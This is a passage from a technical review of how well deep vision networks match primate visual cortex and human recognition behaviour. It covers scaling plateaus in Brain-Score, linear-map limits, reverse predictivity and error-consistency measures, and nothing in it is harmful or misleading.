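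The behavioural limit of 1 is much less certain than the formula suggests. The curve implies that a score of 0.9 would take about 10¹⁹ units, a trillion times more than the largest run. The limit also depends heavily on the form of the equation. A curve invented for comparison, S = 0.7 − 1.34 · C^−0.106, stays within about 0.01 of the published one from C = 10⁴ to 10⁷, yet never exceeds 0.7. A power law of this kind also can't turn downwards, so it could not predict a later decline. The experiment shows that behavioural alignment was still rising at the largest scale tested, but not where it would stop.

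The neural plateau has better support because the largest networks were already close to it. Gokce and Schrimpf also scored 94 pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on far larger datasets. These matched human behaviour better than the networks trained only on ImageNet or EcoSet, but their neural scores levelled off in the same way.

The plateau in neural scores affects how to interpret the comparisons of objectives. Xie's trained ResNet-50 networks had mean neural scores between 0.399 and 0.430 on Brain-Score's public benchmarks. If the two studies' scores are on the same scale, all of these networks were close to the plateau, where even a substantial difference in training might change the neural score very little. Their behavioural scores had much more room to differ.

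### Which scores gain most

Scale improved behavioural alignment most, followed by alignment with IT, V4, V2 and V1, partly because the scores start at different levels. Some untrained networks, especially convolutional ones such as ResNets and EfficientNets, already had clear neural alignment, but every untrained network had almost no behavioural alignment. Xie's untrained ResNet-50 shows the same contrast, with a neural mean already about half the plateau. Applying the same small filters across an image evidently produces some of what early visual areas do before any learning, but networks have to learn to tell a dog from a bear the way people do.

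More data helped more than more parameters. To compare them, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a second formula with a separate term for each:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

For a given amount of computation C, the best average over all five benchmarks came from increasing the number of training samples in proportion to C^0.7 and the number of parameters in proportion to C^0.3. Ten times the computation therefore calls for about five times as many samples and twice as many parameters. Enlarging the network alone gave an estimated limit of 0.44, compared with 0.46 for adding ImageNet photographs and 0.48 for adding EcoSet photographs.

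The kind of image also mattered. ResNet-18 networks trained on 11 million photographs in 10,450 categories scored close to the ImageNet and EcoSet curves. Those trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, fell below the curves, and training on 1.2 million images of handwritten digits had almost no effect on alignment. These results agree with the low neural scores of the Taskonomy networks, which were trained only on indoor scenes.

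Architecture mattered most when data were scarce. CORnet-S did well with few images, while ConvNeXt and the vision transformers needed many before their scores began to rise. With enough data, the different architectures reached similar scores.

### Training without labels and adversarial training

Gokce and Schrimpf then tested whether the plateau was specific to learning from labels. They trained ResNets of different sizes with SimCLR, a contrastive method that needs no labels, and again found that behavioural alignment rose with computation while neural alignment levelled off. They also tracked alignment in a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer during training with labels, with SimCLR and with DINO, another method that needs no labels. The transformer reached a given level of alignment in far fewer steps without labels than with them, while the ResNet-50 progressed at about the same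 rate under all three methods. Alignment ended at a similar level in every case.

In these experiments, the objective affected how quickly some networks approached the plateau, but not its height. However, all three objectives encourage a network to recognise what is in a photograph despite changes in how it appears, and none was spatial. In Xie's experiment, a network that got better at judging distance did not become more human-like in its recognition errors, so there is little reason to expect scale to raise behavioural alignment under every objective.

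Adversarial fine-tuning shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Ten passes of this training raised the alignment scores of ResNets, but the scores still followed the curves fitted to ordinary networks, so the extra training had much the same effect as more compute. In the follow-up study, it raised the average neural score of a ResNet-152 across eight datasets from 0.523 to 0.539.

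### The plateau in other brain data

Those eight datasets cover a wider range of recordings than the original benchmarks. Three are from macaque neurons, two from functional MRI, and three from EEG or MEG, which measure the brain's electrical or magnetic activity from outside the head. Gokce and colleagues scored the same 600 networks on all eight and found that neural alignment rose and then levelled off on each. Twelve larger networks, with up to 846 million parameters and 2.2 billion training images, followed the same trends even though the fit excluded them.

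The differences among well-known networks are small. Of the nine models compared, Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters, had the highest average score over the eight datasets, at 0.542. AlexNet averaged 0.501 but had the highest score on the recordings from V1 and V2.

In this collection, neural alignment flattened but did not fall. Among networks that correctly named at least 40% of held-out photographs, the more accurate ones still tended to have higher neural scores, with correlations of 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet.

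In a study from Meta, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) varied the size, training images and training length of DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn without labels. They compared the networks with functional MRI scans of eight people and MEG recordings of four, and concluded that all three factors make a network more brain-like. This seems at first to contradict the plateau.

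The size comparison used four networks trained on the same 1.7 billion images. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured brain activity, uncorrected for noise. They are low because they are averaged over many sites that respond weakly to images.

| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Each step makes the network about four times larger, but the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002. The larger networks are reliably better, as Raugel and colleagues report, but gains would also shrink like this near a plateau.

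Three networks of 300 million parameters were each trained on 10 million images, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training. The network trained on ordinary photographs did best in every region examined, including V1, so the match to even early visual areas seems to depend somewhat on the type of training image. However, the brain data were also responses to ordinary photographs, which may favour that network.

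Raugel and colleagues also measured when each score reached half its final value during training. In the largest network, with 7 billion parameters, the overall score did so after about 2% of training, or some 800 million image presentations. That is about six times as many as in 100 passes through ImageNet. Regions near V1 reached half their final scores first and prefrontal regions last, with a correlation of 0.91 between a region's distance from V1 and the time it took. Larger networks also gained most in these higher regions. The order Gokce and Schrimpf found from V1 to IT thus seems to continue beyond the ventral stream, and a benchmark that ends at IT may miss some of the gains from scale. Raugel and colleagues did not measure behaviour, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the two kinds of alignment separated.

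### What the plateau could mean

Gokce and Schrimpf interpret the plateau as a limit of current models and conclude that better models of the ventral stream will need new architectures or training methods. But a neural score also depends on the recordings and the linear map, and either could limit the score.

The height of the plateau depends on the recordings. After correction for noise, the same ordinary ResNet-152 scored 0.794 on the largest macaque dataset and 0.251 on one of the EEG datasets. A figure such as 0.48 therefore does not measure the share of the brain's visual processing that models have captured.

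Some benchmarks may also be saturated. *Only Brains Align with Brains* used scans of people watching videos and found that the best models predicted a person's brain activity through a linear map at least as well as another person's brain activity did. It concludes that the benchmark is saturated for almost all brain regions. Models have a slight advantage in this comparison because their activity has none of the noise in a scan. Even so, a much better model might score no higher than current ones on such data.

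The linear map also limits the score. When Gokce and colleagues kept a network fixed and used more images to fit the map, the network's score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. This produced larger gains than anything else they tried. Part of the gap to the noise ceiling therefore comes from having too few images to fit the map well.

A more flexible map, based on attention, helped on some datasets. It learns what to take from different parts of the image and shares this step across subjects. It raised the score on the largest macaque dataset from 0.801 to 0.846, but it did worse than the linear map on two of the six datasets tested, and the average rose only from 0.516 to 0.527. A map based on a small neural network did worse than the linear one.

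A better map would remove the plateau only if it helped large, well-trained networks more than small ones. RSA and CKA, which use no fitted map, showed a pattern similar to that of the main scores, though weaker, which suggests that the map does not fully explain the plateau. This check is incomplete because it used layers selected by the linear fit.

The choice of layer can hide a benefit of scale. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) examined neural decoding, which reconstructs the image a person saw from their brain activity. Larger networks consistently helped when brain activity was matched to the best intermediate layer, but not when it was matched to the final layer. Gokce and Schrimpf chose a suitable layer for each brain area, so layer choice probably doesn't explain their plateau. It could explain why some other studies find no benefit from larger networks.

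The recordings and the map seem to account for much of the plateau's height, but it recurs across eight datasets, which suggests that something the networks share also contributes. Fine-tuning on neural data raises the scores of some trained networks a little further. This suggests that the usual training objectives leave some of the networks' capacity unused, so the shared factor need not be a limit of their architecture.

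### Why behavioural alignment rises here and falls elsewhere

Other studies report that better networks behave no more like humans than worse ones do, or even less like them. These results can be compatible with Gokce and Schrimpf's because they come from different tasks and ranges of models.

More than half of the 620 networks in Gokce and Schrimpf's collection named fewer than 40% of held-out photographs correctly. Networks this inaccurate make many mistakes that no person would make, and removing those mistakes brings their pattern of errors closer to the human one. Linsley and colleagues surveyed many far more accurate networks, and neural alignment with IT declined among the more accurate ones in their survey. Agreement with people's ClickMe maps also fell among those networks, but the maps show which parts of an image matter to an observer, which i2n does not measure. Muttenthaler and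 colleagues also studied already-trained networks, and found that accuracy and size had almost no relation to agreement with people on the odd-one-out task.

Higher accuracy can make a model agree with people more or less, depending on the task. One test in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) has models name objects from their silhouettes and compares each answer with the most common answer among ten people, whether or not that answer is right. If people's most common answer is right for 70 out of 100 silhouettes, a network that names every silhouette correctly agrees with people on only 70, while one that gives the same answers as people, including the mistakes, agrees on all 100. The paper finds that higher accuracy and closer agreement with people do not go together on this test.

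The same could eventually happen with i2n, which is also higher when a network makes the same mistakes as people. So far, most of the differences between the networks' behaviour and people's seem to be errors that better training removes. But if networks came to recognise the test images more reliably than people who see them for a tenth of a second, further gains in accuracy could lower the score.

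Models can still differ substantially from people on distorted images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared the two on photographs with several kinds of distortion at increasing strengths. Whether one person got an image wrong predicted another person's answer better than almost any model's answer did. Models were also less consistent than people, with some distortions impairing them much more than others. These results measure the size of the gap between models and people, not its trend, so they do not conflict with a rising i2n score.

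Gokce and Schrimpf have released their trained networks, so other researchers could test the same ones on silhouettes, distorted images and the odd-one-out task. If agreement with people rose with scale on i2n but not on these other tests, the choice of task would explain the declines reported elsewhere. If it rose on all of them, the declines would more likely come from the more accurate networks included in those studies.

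## Tests of what the neural score measures

A neural score compares neurons with a fitted combination of a model's units, so two networks can have the same score while representing different things. Researchers have examined what a high score means by predicting the model's units from neurons, using other brains as the standard, using models to control neurons, and changing the images and recording conditions. Their results are relevant to Xie's experiment, in which a distance-trained network predicted IT almost as well as a category-trained one, but its recognition errors were much less like those of humans.

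### What a linear map can leave out

The linear map predicts each of the 168 IT sites in the public benchmark with its own weighted sum of thousands of model units. Testing on held-out images prevents the map from scoring well by memorising responses, but it doesn't lower a model's score for having signals that no recorded neuron shares.

Suppose a layer has ten units that carry ten independent signals of equal strength. One group of neurons follows the first signal, an equally large group follows the second, and no neuron follows the other eight. Without noise, the measures would come out as follows:

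| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural variance that the model predicts | 100% |
| Model variance that the neurons predict | 20% |
| Linear CKA | √(2/10) ≈ 0.45 |

The other eight signals could carry any information. Training on distance might fill them with information about depth, while training on categories might fill them with information that separates dogs from bears. Neural predictivity would be 100% in both cases, but the behavioural scores could be far apart because a classifier that names objects can use all ten signals.

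This explanation has a limit, because a linear classifier can identify objects from IT activity. If a model predicted every IT neuron perfectly, applying that classifier to its predictions would amount to a linear classifier on the model's own units, with the same errors as the one on IT. A dissociation therefore requires either that the behavioural classifier relies on other signals or that the model fails to predict the part of IT that recognition depends on. The second could easily be true. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, notes that networks account for only about half of the variance in IT neurons, and that this figure has hardly changed in ten years.

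Fitting also makes different networks look more alike. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, compared nine architectures with brain scans of people viewing 62 pictures of objects. They used RSA, with and without first reweighting each network's features to fit the scans, and tested the results on other images and people. Trained networks captured 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and reweighting improved the match by a further 124%. After training and reweighting, all nine matched the scans about equally well. The networks evidently contained useful features in the wrong proportions, which reweighting corrected. Differences in these proportions can still affect perceived similarity. All nine networks learned to name objects, so the study doesn't show whether fitting also hides differences between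 objectives.

Language models can predict visual activity without processing an image. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tested vision models, language models and models trained on both images and text against recordings from four people and six macaques who viewed the same 1,000 captioned photographs. The pattern of scores across models was very similar in the two species. Monkeys have no language, which casts doubt on some researchers' interpretation of language models' success as a sign that language shapes human visual cortex. A simpler explanation is that captions and neurons both reflect what is in the photograph, and a linear map can use what they have in common. The same could be true of a distance-trained network, whose activity also depends on the shapes, sizes and positions of objects in view.

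### Strong and weak directions in a model's activity

A regression can't use all of a model's signals equally well. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, used a mathematical theory of ridge regression to explain which ones it can use. They divided a model's activity into independent directions and expressed the expected error on new images as a sum over them:

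E = Σᵢ Wᵢ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ = [1 / (1 − γ)] · [κ / (pλᵢ + κ)]²

Here λᵢ is how much the model's activity varies along direction i, Wᵢ is the share of the neural response that lies along it, and p is the number of images used for the fit. κ and γ depend on the ridge penalty, p and all the λs. The regression learns a direction well when pλᵢ is much larger than κ. A neuron is therefore easy to predict if its response lies along directions in which the model's activity varies strongly.

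Two quite different models can have almost the same error. Setting κ to 1 and leaving out the factor with γ keeps the arithmetic simple.

- In model A, 70% of the neural response lies along a strong direction (pλ = 9) and 30% along a weak one (pλ = 0.1). The error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.83 ≈ 0.25.
- In model B, the response is spread evenly over ten directions of medium strength (pλ = 1). The error is 10 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25.

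Model A misses one direction almost completely, while model B partially captures ten. Canatar and colleagues measure this difference with the effective number of directions that contribute to the error, about 1 for model A and 10 for model B. When they applied the theory to many networks and recordings from visual cortex, they found that several kinds of geometry gave low prediction error.

The formula also shows why Gokce and colleagues could raise a network's score by fitting the map on more images. With a larger p, the regression can fit weaker directions.

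Neural and behavioural scores could diverge for the same reason. The classifier behind i2n learns from 2,160 images, or 90 per object, so it too will have trouble with information in weak directions. A distance-trained network might represent the difference between dogs and bears so weakly that 90 examples of each are not enough to find it. If so, its behavioural score should rise when the classifier has many more examples. If the score stayed low, the information would probably be absent from the penultimate layer or present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

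### Predicting the model from the brain

The invented ten-signal model looked perfect in one direction and poor in the other. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used this contrast to test real networks. Reverse predictivity is how accurately recorded neurons predict the responses of model units. The experimenter fits a linear map from the IT sites to each unit, tests it on held-out images and averages the results over units. A model gets a low reverse score if many of its units carry signals that are missing from the recordings.

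The experiment used 1,320 images of ten objects, including a bear, an elephant, a face and a car, against natural backgrounds. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a further 300 images showing the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. Recordings came from 288 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. The macaques performed all 45 two-way discriminations among the objects, and 80 people supplied the human choices.

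Models that explained about 50% of the variance in IT often contained units that IT activity could not predict. The two monkeys' IT activity predicted each other about equally well. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the asymmetry between models and IT reflects a real mismatch, and that the networks have dimensions the brain lacks.

The comparison between monkeys is important but not conclusive, because two similar samples of neurons should predict each other about equally well even if each misses most of what IT represents. With 288 sites, some model signals that seem absent from IT could be present in neurons that nobody recorded. Two more informative questions are whether IT predicts another monkey's IT better than it predicts model units, and whether reverse predictivity levels off as the number of sites grows.

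The asymmetry is linked to behaviour, so it is more than a matter of sampling. *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, a conference abstract by Muzellec and Kar (2025), compared the tenth of a network's units that IT predicted best with the tenth that it predicted worst. The best-predicted units were significantly better at predicting how well people and macaques told the objects apart, and this held across object categories. Similarly, the IT neurons in one monkey that the other monkey's IT predicted best were better at predicting human behaviour. The asymmetry itself appeared in AlexNet, Inception-v3, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

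Of the tests of the neural score, this one offers the most direct explanation of how a network can match neural responses but not behaviour. Units that IT does not share need not lower a network's forward predictivity, but a classifier trained to name objects may depend on them and make errors that primates don't. If this explanation is right, Xie's distance-trained network should have more such units than the category-trained one. Measuring reverse predictivity in both networks would test this. The measurement should include the penultimate layer, because behavioural scores come from there and the layer used to model IT is usually earlier.

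The test's result also has to be compatible with Chen and Bonner's finding that networks and brains share a small set of universal dimensions. Mineault suggests that both can be true because the shared dimensions account for much of a network's variance, so RSA mainly reflects them. The remaining dimensions are individually weak but numerous, and they affect reverse predictivity, which weights every unit equally. A measure can therefore show strong agreement or a large mismatch in the same network, depending on how much weight it gives the weak dimensions.

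Modellers can now use the measure on Brain-Score, which accepted the code submission *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark* (Muzellec, 2026) in March 2026. The submission applies the measure to the platform's existing IT recordings. AlexNet scored 0.10 in the accompanying test.

### Raising reverse predictivity by changing the geometry

Muzellec and Kar found that reverse predictivity depends on a network's training objective, its number of feature dimensions and its resistance to adversarial changes. Mineault notes that adversarially trained networks score higher and suggests that ordinary networks pick up many brittle features that the brain doesn't use.

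Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to change the score by controlling how variance is spread across a network's dimensions. If one ranks the dimensions from strongest to weakest, the variance of the i-th often falls roughly as

varianceᵢ ∝ i^−α

A larger α concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with the contrastive method SimCLR and added a penalty for departing from a target value α*:

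L = L_contrastive + c · |α − α*|

where c sets the strength of the penalty. They applied it to one late layer of the network and estimated α from the 5th to the 15th dimension. The training data consisted of 100 ImageNet photographs from each of 1,000 categories, a fifth of which they held back for validation. The recordings, from 168 IT sites, played no part in training.

With the stronger of the two penalties for which they report full results, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29% at the highest values of α. The combined score, which is the harmonic mean of forward predictivity F and reverse predictivity R,

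B = 2FR / (F + R)

rose from about 20% to 31%.

These figures suggest that the accompanying loss of forward predictivity was substantial, although the paper calls it modest. If the figures describe the same typical networks, the formula implies a fall from roughly 60% to about 33%. Rounding makes the first percentage uncertain, but the fall would be substantial even with a generous allowance for that. Among the fifth of units that IT predicted best, forward predictivity was 37% at the highest values of α.

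It is also unclear whether the networks became more brain-like. The penalty reduced their effective number of dimensions, and a network with fewer independent signals is easier to predict. If the invented ten-signal model lost six of the signals that neurons do not share, its reverse score would rise from 20% to 50%, even though it would have no more signals in common with the brain. Removing unshared signals might still improve behaviour if they cause errors that humans don't make. Kostousov and colleagues showed that training can change the asymmetry, but they didn't measure behaviour, so they didn't show that changing it brings recognition errors closer to a primate's.

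### Other brains as the standard

The noise ceiling doesn't indicate how similar two healthy brains are. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard that does, which they called the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of people or animals and its internal activity resembles a brain as closely as another brain does. For a chosen measure S, the second condition is

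average S(model, brain i) ≥ average S(brain j, brain i)

where i and j are different individuals. Xie's distance-trained network would fail on behaviour alone, whatever its neural score.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* applied the neural half of this test to 47 vision models, using its scans of people watching videos. With a linear map, the best model for each region reached or exceeded the brain-to-brain level in 13 of 19 visual regions and reached 79% to 97% of that level in the other six. RSA gave lower scores. The table shows scores for two of the top models, where 1 is the brain-to-brain level. V-JEPA 2 learns from videos without labels.

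| Model and measure | V1 | V4 | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (largest version), linear map | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| V-JEPA 2 (largest version), RSA | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, linear map | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, RSA | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The same model can therefore score as high as another person's brain on one measure and well below it on another. In PIT, the fitted map seems to compensate for a large difference between how the models and people arrange the videos by similarity. Averaging the scans of the other nine people reduces the noise in the comparison and gives a substantially higher reference level, which the paper suggests may be a more meaningful target.

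A model might pass with a linear map only because the map is too flexible. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose using real animals to decide how much flexibility to allow. The strictest map would pair each model unit with one neuron, but two animals of the same species might fail that test, and then it would be unreasonable to demand that a model pass it. They propose finding the strictest class of maps that still accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's, then using that class to map from model to brain and from brain to model.

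Thobani and colleagues identified such classes for a population of simulated networks, for mice and for people. The resulting maps predicted activity accurately and distinguished between brain areas, so a stricter comparison need not predict less accurately. Applying this method to Xie's networks would show whether the near-tie in IT depends on an overly flexible map. If the distance-trained network fell behind, some of the behavioural difference missing from the original IT scores would already be present in the layer compared with IT. If the tie remained, the behavioural difference would more likely come from later layers or from the behavioural test.

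### Patterns across regions and dimensions

Models that predict one brain region equally well may differ in how well they predict the others. *Only Brains Align with Brains* uses this idea in a method called alignment pattern analysis. The researchers use one person's activity in a region such as V1 to predict another person's activity in all 19 regions. The 19 scores form V1's alignment pattern. The researchers then use the model layer that best matches V1 to predict the same 19 regions, and correlate the two patterns.

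Suppose that activity in one person's V1 predicts V1, V2, V4 and PIT in another person with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. A model layer with scores of 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 has a pattern that correlates with the brain's at 0.97. A layer with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9 predicts V1 equally well, but its pattern correlates with the brain's at only 0.37. Because this second layer predicts all four areas well, it is useful for predicting responses but is not a specific model of V1.

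The patterns were consistent from person to person, with RSA-based correlations ranging from 0.68 for V4 to 0.91 for V1. In some regions, especially early ones, the patterns also resembled the anatomical connections measured in 1,065 people. No model matched the human patterns as closely as people matched each other, and the models with the highest ordinary scores often did not have the most brain-like patterns. V-JEPA models in particular did badly on this comparison in most regions.

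This analysis helps distinguish models with equal neural scores, but it doesn't by itself explain a behavioural difference between them. A layer could predict too many regions and still support human-like recognition, or it could have the right pattern but lack the information needed to tell a dog from a bear. The study didn't relate its patterns to behaviour, but scoring its Taskonomy networks on i2n would allow that comparison.

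Another recent method examines which dimensions of brain activity a model recovers. The experimenter uses repeated scans to find dimensions of a person's responses that are reproducible across sets of trials, then predicts the responses from a model or a second person's brain activity and measures how strongly the prediction recovers each dimension. In scans of eight people, responses in early and intermediate visual cortex contained only a few reproducible dimensions.

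A recovery profile could reveal a gap that an average score hides. If five dimensions each account for 18% of the reproducible variance and a sixth for 10%, a model that recovers only the first five still scores 90%. The sixth might carry the differences between images of the same object, which i2n measures. Two models could then behave very differently despite having nearly equal neural predictivity. To test this explanation, researchers would need recovery profiles for IT and a way to identify the dimensions on which recognition depends.

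### Using models to control neurons

A good model of a neuron should also let experimenters control the neuron. They use the model to design images that should raise or lower the neuron's firing by specified amounts, then show the images to an animal. This is a harder test than predicting responses to photographs, because the images are based on the model's predictions about what drives the neuron, and any mistake in those predictions will show up in the neuron's responses.

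Prince (2025) describes such a test, which compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial changes. Both networks predicted neural responses to a varied set of natural images about equally well. But images designed with the adversarially trained network gave much better control of IT neurons. In one monkey, control, measured as a correlation over five recording channels, averaged 0.711 for that network and 0.308 for the ordinary one. Results in the other monkey were consistent.

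Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a larger test. Each series of images was designed to produce 11 firing rates, some far above or below a neuron's usual range. The test again revealed differences between leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well.

These experiments show that a change in training can alter how a network models IT without altering its ordinary neural score. The same could have happened when Xie and colleagues replaced category training with distance training. However, the experiments measured control of single neurons, not recognition errors, and both versions of ResNet-50 in the 2025 test were recognition networks. Comparing images designed with category-trained and distance-trained networks would test this possibility more directly.

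### Unusual images, late responses and active tasks

Researchers usually test a linear map on the same kind of images they used to fit it. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) also tested 38 models on other kinds of images, and the models predicted neural responses to these less well. Adversarially trained networks often generalised substantially better, although greater resistance to adversarial changes did not guarantee a better score. How well a network recognised unusual images did not indicate how well it would predict neurons' responses to them.

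That last result is another separation of recognition from neural prediction, though it concerns accuracy, not the pattern of errors. Unusual images probably don't explain Xie's dissociation, since the IT benchmark and i2n both use artificial pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. But the result suggests that the near-tie between distance and category training might not hold for drawings, silhouettes or other images unlike those in the benchmark.

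The timing of IT responses is more closely connected to behaviour. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found hundreds of images that primates recognise better than feedforward networks do. They compared these with images that primates recognise equally well but on which the networks have no disadvantage. IT activity took about 30 milliseconds longer to become sufficient to identify the object in the images that were hard for the networks. Feedforward networks predicted these late responses poorly. Very deep networks and shallower recurrent networks predicted them better, which suggests that extra layers can partly substitute for recurrence.

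Brain-Score's IT benchmark averages each site's firing from 70 to 170 milliseconds, so it combines early and later activity. A network could score well by matching the early part while missing the later activity that difficult images require. This would help explain why networks that predict IT reasonably well still make different errors from primates. It is a less convincing explanation for the gap between Xie's networks, because both had the same feedforward architecture and the category-trained one still scored four times as high on behaviour as the distance-trained one.

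Animals in the standard recordings also view the images passively. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared passive viewing with an active recognition task. Forward predictivity was lower during the task, although the researchers had expected it to be higher because the networks had learned to recognise objects. The drop was much larger for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds. Overall reverse predictivity did not differ significantly between the two conditions. IT activity recorded during the task was better than activity recorded during passive viewing at predicting which images the animals would get right.

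The benchmark therefore measures IT in a condition that suits the models and is less closely related to behaviour. Two networks could score the same on passive recordings but differently on active ones, particularly in the late responses, which fall just outside Brain-Score's time window. Scoring Xie's networks on both kinds of recording would show whether this happens.

A similar weakness appears with moving objects. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared image and video networks with people and macaque IT. Most video-recognition networks generalised poorly when objects' appearance changed but their motion did not, whereas people and IT generalised well. Networks trained to predict how a scene will develop also generalised well and corresponded most closely to IT, so the behavioural and neural evidence favoured the same objective here. But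 IT responses changed over time, from mainly reflecting appearance to representing motion regardless of appearance, and no model reproduced that change.

### The case for linear prediction

Linear maps remain the standard partly because a neuron, to a first approximation, adds up weighted inputs from other neurons, so a downstream brain area could compute a linear readout. If a linear map can extract a signal from a layer, the signal is available there in a directly usable form. A more powerful map could perform much of the visual processing itself, and a good score would then be weak evidence about the model. Some fitting is unavoidable, because a model's units have no known counterparts among an animal's neurons.

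This argument supports linear readout in general better than it supports the benchmark's use of it. Recognition depends on what later areas can read from IT, but the benchmark predicts IT responses from the model's layer, as if that layer were one step before IT. A high score shows that much of the IT response can be read linearly from the layer. It doesn't show whether the rest of the brain could get the same information from IT as from the layer. Reverse predictivity comes closer to testing that.

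Training also affects the score. In Xie's experiment, training on distance nearly doubled IT predictivity, so a linear map from random features could not produce the same result. The Taskonomy network trained to reproduce its input showed that not every training objective works. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* found that trained networks are generally easier to tell from untrained ones when the map may use only a few units. This limit keeps the advantages of linear prediction and makes it harder to assemble a neuron's response from many unrelated signals.

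Whether the remaining flexibility matters depends on what the model is for. A model that accurately forecasts responses can help an experimenter choose images, even if it works quite differently from the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether such models will help them understand how brains work. Comparing training objectives requires finer distinctions than forecasting does. In Xie's experiment, the gain in IT score from distance training was nearly eight times the difference between distance and category training. A score can therefore be precise enough to detect the gain from training but too coarse for interpreting the difference between objectives.

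## Tests of what the behavioural score measures

A network can make the same choices as people by different means. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates this with two sorting programs that follow different procedures but always return the same list. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. A behavioural score also depends on the task, the readout that turns a network's activity into choices, and the network's overall accuracy. Xie and colleagues used one task and one readout, so any of these three factors could have contributed to the low i2n scores of their spatially trained networks.

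### Different tasks, different rankings

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks trained on ImageNet with people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The pictures were ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers measured error consistency, which is agreement on which pictures were answered correctly, beyond what accuracy alone would produce.

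The errors of networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more human-like on silhouettes and less human-like on ordinary photographs. On the other two kinds of picture, accuracy made no difference. Only two people judged the ordinary photographs, so the result for those is the weakest of the four. Even so, a study that used only one of the four image sets could have concluded that the errors of more accurate networks are more human-like, less human-like or no different.

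Two measures of recognition errors can also give different results for the same network. CORnet-S, a small recurrent network, had the highest Brain-Score of its time and did well on Rajalingham and colleagues' image-by-image comparison. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, its error consistency with people averaged 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50 and 0.080 for AlexNet. Error consistency was 0.331 between people and 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50. The recurrent connections in CORnet-S evidently did not make its errors on these images more like people's.

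Judgements of similarity give yet another ranking, in which networks trained on a few coarse classes do well.

### What error consistency corrects and what it misses

Suppose a person and a network each name the objects in 100 pictures, and each gets 70 right.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 pictures, compared with 58 expected by chance (49 that both get right and 9 that both get wrong), so

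κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A second network gets 90 pictures right, and its errors are independent of the person's. The network and the person are both right on 63 pictures and both wrong on 3, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0. Because κ corrects for chance agreement, the network's higher accuracy does not raise its score by itself.

A third network gets 95 pictures right, and the person also misses the five it misses, so its errors match the person's as closely as that accuracy allows. But the two agree on only 75 pictures, with 68 expected by chance, so κ is 0.07 / 0.32 ≈ 0.22. That is less than half the score of the first network, which made ten errors the person did not make. A network that gets every picture right has a κ of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes.

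A difference in accuracy therefore limits how high κ can go. If the two accuracies differ by d, then

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

If two accuracies differ by 0.4, κ cannot exceed 0.31, and the limit is often lower because it also depends on the accuracies themselves. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%, so κ cannot exceed about 0.56 however similar their errors are.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive reading of κ. They imagine a network that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on a share p of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals p. Otherwise

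κ = p · (1 − Σ P₁²) / (1 − Σ P₁P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the proportions of right and wrong answers for the person and the network, and each sum has one term for right and one for wrong. When the person is right exactly half the time, the fraction equals 1 and κ equals p whatever the network's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using pictures that people get wrong about as often as right when comparing networks of different accuracy. With easier pictures, a network can lose points simply for being right more often than people.

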